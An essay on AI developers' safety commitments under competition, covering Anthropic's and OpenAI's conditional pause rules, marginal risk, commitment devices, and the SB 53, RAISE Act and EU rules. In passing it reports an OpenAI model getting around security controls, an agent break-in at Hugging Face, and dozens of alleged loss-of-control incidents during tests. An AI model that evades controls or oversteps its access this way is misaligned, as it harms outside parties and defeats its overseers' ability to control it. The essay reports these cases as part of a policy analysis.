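Some evidence also comes from people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models, describes the rules. A safe round moves a player forward by 1 and has a cost, while an unsafe round moves the player forward by 1.5 but raises that player's own risk of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and whoever is ahead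 wins the prize.

In the experiment, falling behind pushed players toward unsafe choices. The data did not support the planned comparison between risk levels or a role for players' attitudes to risk. Externality cannot explain the unsafe choices, because the setback hurt only the player who took the risk. But the experiment does not show whether players who fell behind and gambled were calculating sensibly or giving in to frustration.

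### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic calls its situation a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. He added that one company's promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

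In the launch example, Kaplan is right unless the rival would have waited. A careful company might therefore make its promise conditional on what rivals do, and Anthropic has done this in several ways.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless, but since the 2026 rewrite it starts with weaker ones and promises to raise them if rivals are careful or far behind. The starting point matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which may be most of the time.

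The current policy contains two promises to delay development and release. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

- **Anthropic is ahead:** if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
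- **Rivals are careful:** if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a rival has introduced, if it can do so at no greater cost. It does not promise to delay for this.

These promises suit a game in which matching the rival is best. They apply when the rival waits or is far behind, but not when a careless rival is close. However, Anthropic binds itself only when it has strong evidence that its rivals are safe or far behind, whereas in the launch example, a developer that counts the whole loss should wait unless its rival is more than 81 percent likely to launch. Anthropic does say that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, so it may act more cautiously than it has promised.

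Karnofsky says that the promises signal intentions and were never meant to solve the coordination problem. Companies know little about one another's unreleased models, let alone their safeguards. He worries that a stricter promise could force Anthropic into a costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea.

Even the existing promise could be expensive. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, an online essay, imagines that Anthropic finds a new model unsafe while holding a two-month lead. Delaying the model costs the company perhaps $2 billion in market value a day, or about $120 billion if the delay lasts the full two months. Staff come under enormous pressure and probably try the cheapest fixes first.

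OpenAI's exception, by contrast, applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A release is easier to verify than a prediction that a rival is about to cross a threshold, so the exception is harder to abuse. Two developers with this rule also could not push each other into weaker safeguards, since each would have to stay more protective than the other. But a careless third company could lead both to weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than its own.

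### Who answers for the shared risk

These exceptions rely on marginal risk, the extra danger that a developer adds. In the example, if the rival launches, the developer's marginal risk is one percentage point, or an expected loss of 40. That is the right figure for a developer that cannot influence its rival.

When both developers use this argument, each can truthfully say that its launch adds one point of risk, given the other's. But together they have created six points of risk and accepted responsibility for only two, so neither answers for the other four.

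Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. The company says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. A Risk Report that justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its rivals' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe any benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Readers would then at least learn about the four missing points, though no company would have to remove them.

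### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the developers' position in July as a prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky had rejected that view in February. He did not think of the race as a coordination problem, and said that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, not a warning.

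His description does not show which of the two views is right, because a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of a pause. The views differ on whether the rival would prefer everyone to wait or everyone to launch. If it would prefer everyone to wait, the companies could gain from an agreement that each could trust. If it would prefer everyone to launch, as developers in the example do when they bear less than 12.5 percent of the loss, no such agreement is possible.

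One such rival may be enough to make a developer launch. Suppose that one developer counts the whole loss and the other bears a tenth of it. The second launches whatever the first does. The first knows this and launches as well, at a value of −140, although it would have waited if its rival also counted the whole loss. This is close to the situation Anthropic says it fears.

Since then, several rivals have said they would like to slow down together. In September, Amodei proposed slowing AI development. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

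A company that planned to race would also have reason to endorse a slowdown, though, because endorsing one requires little of it. Six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Gan points out that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so each still has the same reason to race. The public statements are evidence that the leading American developers might accept a common rule. They provide little evidence about developers elsewhere, or about smaller companies that hope to catch up.

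### Competition as an excuse

A company can blame its rivals whatever its real reasons are. Each developer is also a rival to others, so its speed adds to the pressure they complain about. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this objection to Anthropic's hope of starting a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its good practices. Anthropic has to stay near the front to have that influence, which encourages others to speed up as well.

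Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A shared limit on the pace of development could protect the leader's position. Karnofsky views Anthropic's lead more favorably, since a proposal for everyone to slow down is most credible when it comes from the developer that is ahead.

How a developer uses its lead can show whether rivals are its only reason to hurry. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that if talks with China failed, the United States should develop AI as slowly as it could without losing. By the same standard, a company that hurries only because of rivals should use its lead for safety work and speed up only when someone is about to overtake it. A company that has a comfortable lead and still launches before its safeguards are ready has some other reason to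 hurry, such as myopia or a wish for earlier profits.

Recent conduct partly passes this test. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has paused general release of new advanced models and put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. Lotz adds that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security controls, and that both companies acknowledge that slowing down hurts them competitively. So competition did not prevent these delays, even though neither company had a guarantee that the other would wait.

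It is harder to say whether Anthropic slowed down as much as its lead allowed, because outsiders don't know how long that lead is. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has sometimes made good decisions that required sacrifice and sometimes failed to.

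In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic commits on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but leaves limits on the speed of progress to agreements among companies and governments. A developer that wanted to slow down and was prevented only by its rivals would divide its promises this way, since evaluators hardly slow it down, but so would one that preferred promises requiring little sacrifice. The training delay in November is better evidence of sincerity because it required a sacrifice.

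Companies have rarely cited rivals to defend a particular override. OpenAI and xAI defended their disputed releases by interpreting their own rules narrowly. When Anthropic stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders, it argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. Competition may still have influenced all of these decisions, since a company under pressure from rivals would rather defend its reading of a rule than admit to the pressure. Citing a rival would also oblige OpenAI to admit the change publicly, and could oblige Anthropic to get approval from its board and the Trust.

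## What makes a trigger hard to undo

Myopia, self-interest and competition need different remedies. If an impatient deployment team causes the overrides, leadership can restrain it through ordinary management. If the leaders themselves override the triggers, someone they don't control has to restrain them. And if each company launches because it expects its rivals to launch, a constraint has to cover the rivals too.

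### Why few people pay to be bound

A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that makes it hard or impossible to change one's mind later. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin published the best-known trial of one in 2006. A rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 customers an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, so customers had little reason to open one except to lock up their money. 202 customers (28 percent) opened one. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers who received the offer than in a control group. That average includes customers who declined the account, so the effect on those who accepted was probably much larger.

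Fewer people accept a device that can cost them money. Also in the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman let smokers deposit money they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 percent of those offered the deposit signed up, but smokers who got the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't.

Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, points out that researchers designed almost all the commitment devices people are known to want. Outside experiments, he found only a few, including website-blocking software and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. People in experiments will often accept a restriction but rarely pay for one. In one experiment where they did pay, most paid less than a dollar a year.

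Part of the explanation may be that a mild bias toward the present does little damage. In Laibson's example, a worker who puts in effort e loses e²/2 today and gains e tomorrow. When planning ahead, the worker chooses an effort of 1, which is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the day, a worker who gives tomorrow only 70 percent of its proper weight chooses 0.7, which is worth 0.7 − 0.245 = 0.455. Being bound to the plan would gain this worker 0.045. A worker who gives tomorrow a tenth of its proper weight would gain 0.405, nine times as much.

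Laibson also points to people who don't foresee changing their minds, and to uncertainty that makes a good rule hard to write in advance.

### Whether companies are as reluctant

Companies readily bind their employees with deadlines, required progress reports and check-ins with supervisors, and Laibson thinks workers end up better off as a result. In his account, people choose employers by how well earlier employees did, so a company that gets good work out of its staff attracts more workers. It doesn't need to advertise the restrictions, and usually doesn't.

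This mechanism affects the deployment team but would do little for safety triggers. A missed deadline shows up in a company's results, but a safety trigger mostly prevents rare disasters, so a developer without one can have an excellent record for years. In the invented launch example, 95 of every 100 launches without safeguards end well, so investors and job applicants who judge by past results would favor the company that launched.

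Companies also bind their own leaders when somebody rewards them for it. For example, a company may promise a bank not to take on more debt in return for a cheaper loan. A developer can likewise earn trust by publishing a trigger, but the promise lasts only as long as outsiders can withdraw that trust.

Like some of the people Laibson describes, Anthropic avoids fixed rules because the future is uncertain, and it now calls lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid". In April 2026 Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. That freedom allows Anthropic to be more careful, but it isn't a commitment device, which would have to prevent Anthropic from being less careful.

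### Powerful risk officers at banks

Banks have more experience than AI developers with employees whose job is to restrain profitable activity. In a 2013 paper, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at just over 70 large, listed US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people, and earned a lot relative to the chief executive. The experience and activity of the board's risk committee also counted.

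Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares lost less on the worst trading days. Over the whole period, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have smaller extreme losses the next.

These results do not prove that strong risk officers made banks safer. A cautious board may hire a powerful risk officer and independently avoid bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in caution between banks, but a board that became more cautious could still have strengthened the risk officer and avoided bad loans. The bias could also run the other way, because a bank that plans to take more risk may strengthen its controls first, making them look less useful than they are.

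Still, the study suggests that a risk officer's standing matters, as well as whether a firm has one. A strong officer can restrain the deployment team, and can restrain leadership if the chief executive can't easily overrule or replace the officer. At OpenAI, leadership can overrule or replace the Safety Advisory Group. High pay is also less reassuring at an AI developer than at a bank, because a well-paid officer with a lot of company stock has more to gain from a launch.

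### Trustees and outside reviewers

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to order an external review of a Risk Report. The company also needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and must brief it regularly. These powers apply to leadership, but they work mainly through information. The board must consult the Trust on changes to the policy, but the Trust cannot veto them.

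OpenAI's equivalent has a firmer legal basis. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in exchange for promises about safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the California agreement as binding and says it requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The terms Delaware announced let the committee stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. OpenAI's executives cannot remove that power by editing the Preparedness Framework. But the committee consists of directors, who depend on those executives for much of their information.

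Outside reviewers are more independent of the company than its directors are, but they have less power over it. Anthropic requires that reviewing organizations have no financial interest in it and that individual reviewers have no close personal ties to its staff. Reviewers also cannot depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. They see the Risk Report almost in full and can publish their criticism.

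However, Anthropic must commission such a review only if the Trust requests one, or if a Risk Report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and leaves so much out of its public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers can receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and then have 30 days to comment. The model may already have launched by then, though a bad review could still embarrass Anthropic and influence its next decision.

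About once a year, Anthropic also has an outside party check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could bind itself further without giving up much, such as by promising a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or by requiring the board's approval before it releases models above a certain capability. A minimum budget would be hard to reinterpret, since anyone with the accounts could check whether Anthropic had met it.

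### Staff who report problems

A reporting channel can constrain both the deployment team and leadership if reports reach someone other than the people they concern. Anthropic must tell its board every quarter about reports of possible violations, including those it could not substantiate. It has also promised not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

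California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets protected employees report substantial dangers to public safety, or violations of the law, to the state attorney general or federal regulators without retaliation, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group that qualifies. The law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who noticed that a colleague had hidden a test result might have to rely on other laws.

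### What the law required in December 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that these developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework and review it at least once a year. So a developer that breaks a rule it adopted voluntarily can also be breaking the law.

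SB 53 lets a developer change the rule, provided it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company can discard a commitment just by publishing an updated policy. The law also sets no minimum standard for the framework. Anthropic removed its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

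New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large developers must register with the state and publish a framework, and developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

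The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI puts more limits on what a framework can contain. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is based mainly on the Code. Under this framework, the developer analyzes four kinds of risk for every model (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and defines at least one level of danger beyond what its models can already do. The developer goes ahead with development or release only if it finds the risk acceptable.

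A developer that has signed the Code can still rewrite its framework, but it can't remove these elements and must send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The developer still decides which risks are acceptable.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Voluntary; the AI Act duties behind it have applied since August 2025 |
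| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office for registration and incident reports | European Commission, which enforces the AI Act |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can a developer rewrite its framework? | Yes, if it publishes its reasons within 30 days | Apparently yes, on similar terms | Yes, but it must keep the required elements and notify the AI Office |

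It can be unclear which document a law makes binding. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. If regulators enforce that framework, Anthropic can loosen its better-known policy without changing its legal obligations.

### Whether the fines are large enough

In the launch example, the doer would wait if launching brought an immediate penalty of more than 10, or a later one of more than 100. If the 100 that a launch earns stands for $1 billion, those thresholds are $100 million and $1 billion. A single fine under SB 53 can be at most $1 million.

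The European maximum is much higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it comes to $600 million, or 60 units. That would deter a farsighted developer that bears a tenth of the harm, since launching alone gains it only 10. But if the developer thinks it has a one in ten chance of being fined, the expected penalty is only 6, and it launches. A myopic developer that is certain to be fined, but only years later, also counts the penalty as 6.

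### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have announced any fines under SB 53, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex has not led to a public penalty. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, an omission that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers a mistake. New York's law may have a similar gap, because it counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. New York is still building its enforcement staff, and its attorney general announced a dedicated team on November 17, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

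The European Commission was due to gain the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. It does not appear to have fined a developer over a safety framework yet.

California has instead used older laws. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to stop the practices (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

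The suit could constrain OpenAI's leadership in a way that SB 53 does not, because OpenAI can amend its own framework under SB 53 but would need a judge's permission to amend a court order. The suit also directly addresses harm to outsiders. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

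The investigation has shown why self-reporting is a weak constraint. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If the numbers are right, outsiders knew of only about a third of the incidents until the state asked. No court has ruled on the claim, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for leaving some incidents out.

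Lawsuits like this may also lead a company's lawyers to make its next safety framework shorter and vaguer. Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, and SB 53 likewise holds developers to what they have written. A legal minimum for what a framework must contain, as in the EU, would limit how short and vague it could be.

### How far the laws reach rivals

In mid-2026 Illinois passed a law similar to those in California and New York, and these three states are too important for large developers to ignore. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks many developers will follow the strictest common standard everywhere, creating something like a national rule. Several things could prevent this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that federal policy may lead to challenges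 to some of these laws. The main duties also don't apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

Even where the state laws apply to every rival, they only require each company to follow its own rules, which it can write loosely or loosen later. So a developer still can't count on its rivals to wait, though it can see what they have promised in their published rules.

### The danger of locking in a mistake

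Rules that are hard to undo can preserve errors, and some early safety rules turned out to be badly designed. Anthropic's first policy included specific requirements, such as using 1 percent of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities and leaving a sixfold margin between tested models and dangerous ones. Anthropic replaced these with general requirements in 2024, having found that specific methods could become outdated and that the science was too immature to determine how big the margin should be. If the company had been unable to change the policy, its staff might have had to keep following instructions they no longer believed in.

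Legislators face the same difficulty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes a choice between acting early, which may entrench ineffective policies, and waiting, which may leave society exposed. Its contributors favor letting companies design their own practices while the government checks their claims, so that lawmakers have better evidence for the next law. ARI replies that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance. But ARI also worries about lock-in because Congress can take years to update a law, so it wants a federal agency authorized to change which models and developers are covered. California considered giving its attorney general rulemaking power but dropped the idea, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

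The objection is strong against rules that nobody can change. A developer could avoid the problem by allowing changes to its rules but preventing its leaders from loosening them on the spot.

### Changes that take effect later

One way to do this is to let leaders loosen a trigger only after a fixed delay, such as six months. Suppose the doer in the launch example wants to amend the rule. If the amendment takes effect today, launching is worth 80 to the doer and waiting is worth 70, so the doer amends the rule. If it takes effect in six months, the earnings from the launch are also in the future, so the doer counts them at a tenth too. Launching is then worth a tenth of −100, or −10, and waiting is worth a tenth of 70, or 7. The delay alone is enough to make the doer leave the rule in place.

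A delay works less well against the other causes. A farsighted developer that bears only a tenth of the loss values launching at 80 and waiting at 70, no matter when the change takes effect. It therefore files its amendment early. The delay would at least give employees, customers and regulators time to object. But if a careless rival launches during the delay, the developer has to follow a rule that may no longer protect anyone.

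SB 53 works almost the opposite way, because a developer can change its framework, launch a model, and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. Anthropic goes a little further by publishing changes on or before the day they take effect. Requiring 30 days' advance notice would be a small change to the law, but it would prevent a company from rewriting a trigger in the week of a launch. Lawmakers could exempt changes that only make the rules stricter.

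### Changes that need outside consent

Many amendments tighten some requirements and loosen others, so somebody has to judge their overall effect. Leaders who want a launch are badly placed to do this, which is an argument for requiring an outsider's consent. Suppose leaders propose ten changes. Six are honest updates worth 10 each, and four are attempts to escape a trigger, each of which does 30 of damage. The total is 60 − 120 = −60 if leaders can amend freely, and 0 if nobody can amend anything. Now suppose an outside trustee approves 80 percent of the honest updates and 25 percent of the escapes. The total is 48 − 30 = 18, so even a fallible trustee does better than either extreme.

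However, if the trustee lets more than 40 percent of the escapes through, a rule that nobody can change would be better. A trustee who hears only the company's side could easily let that many through.

Anthropic could adopt this device without creating a new institution, since its Trust already has to approve some company decisions. Requiring the Trust's approval for amendments that loosen the policy would constrain leadership directly. It would not constrain other developers, so Anthropic might fall behind companies whose leaders can still change their rules quickly.

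To cover every developer, the consent would have to come from a body with authority over the whole industry. Anthropic's policy recommends something close to this, with third parties governing all the relevant developers, deciding which of them must make a case for the safety of their systems, and judging whether each case is good enough. It also recommends that countries coordinate their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. California, New York and the EU still leave the first judgment about acceptable risk to the developer.
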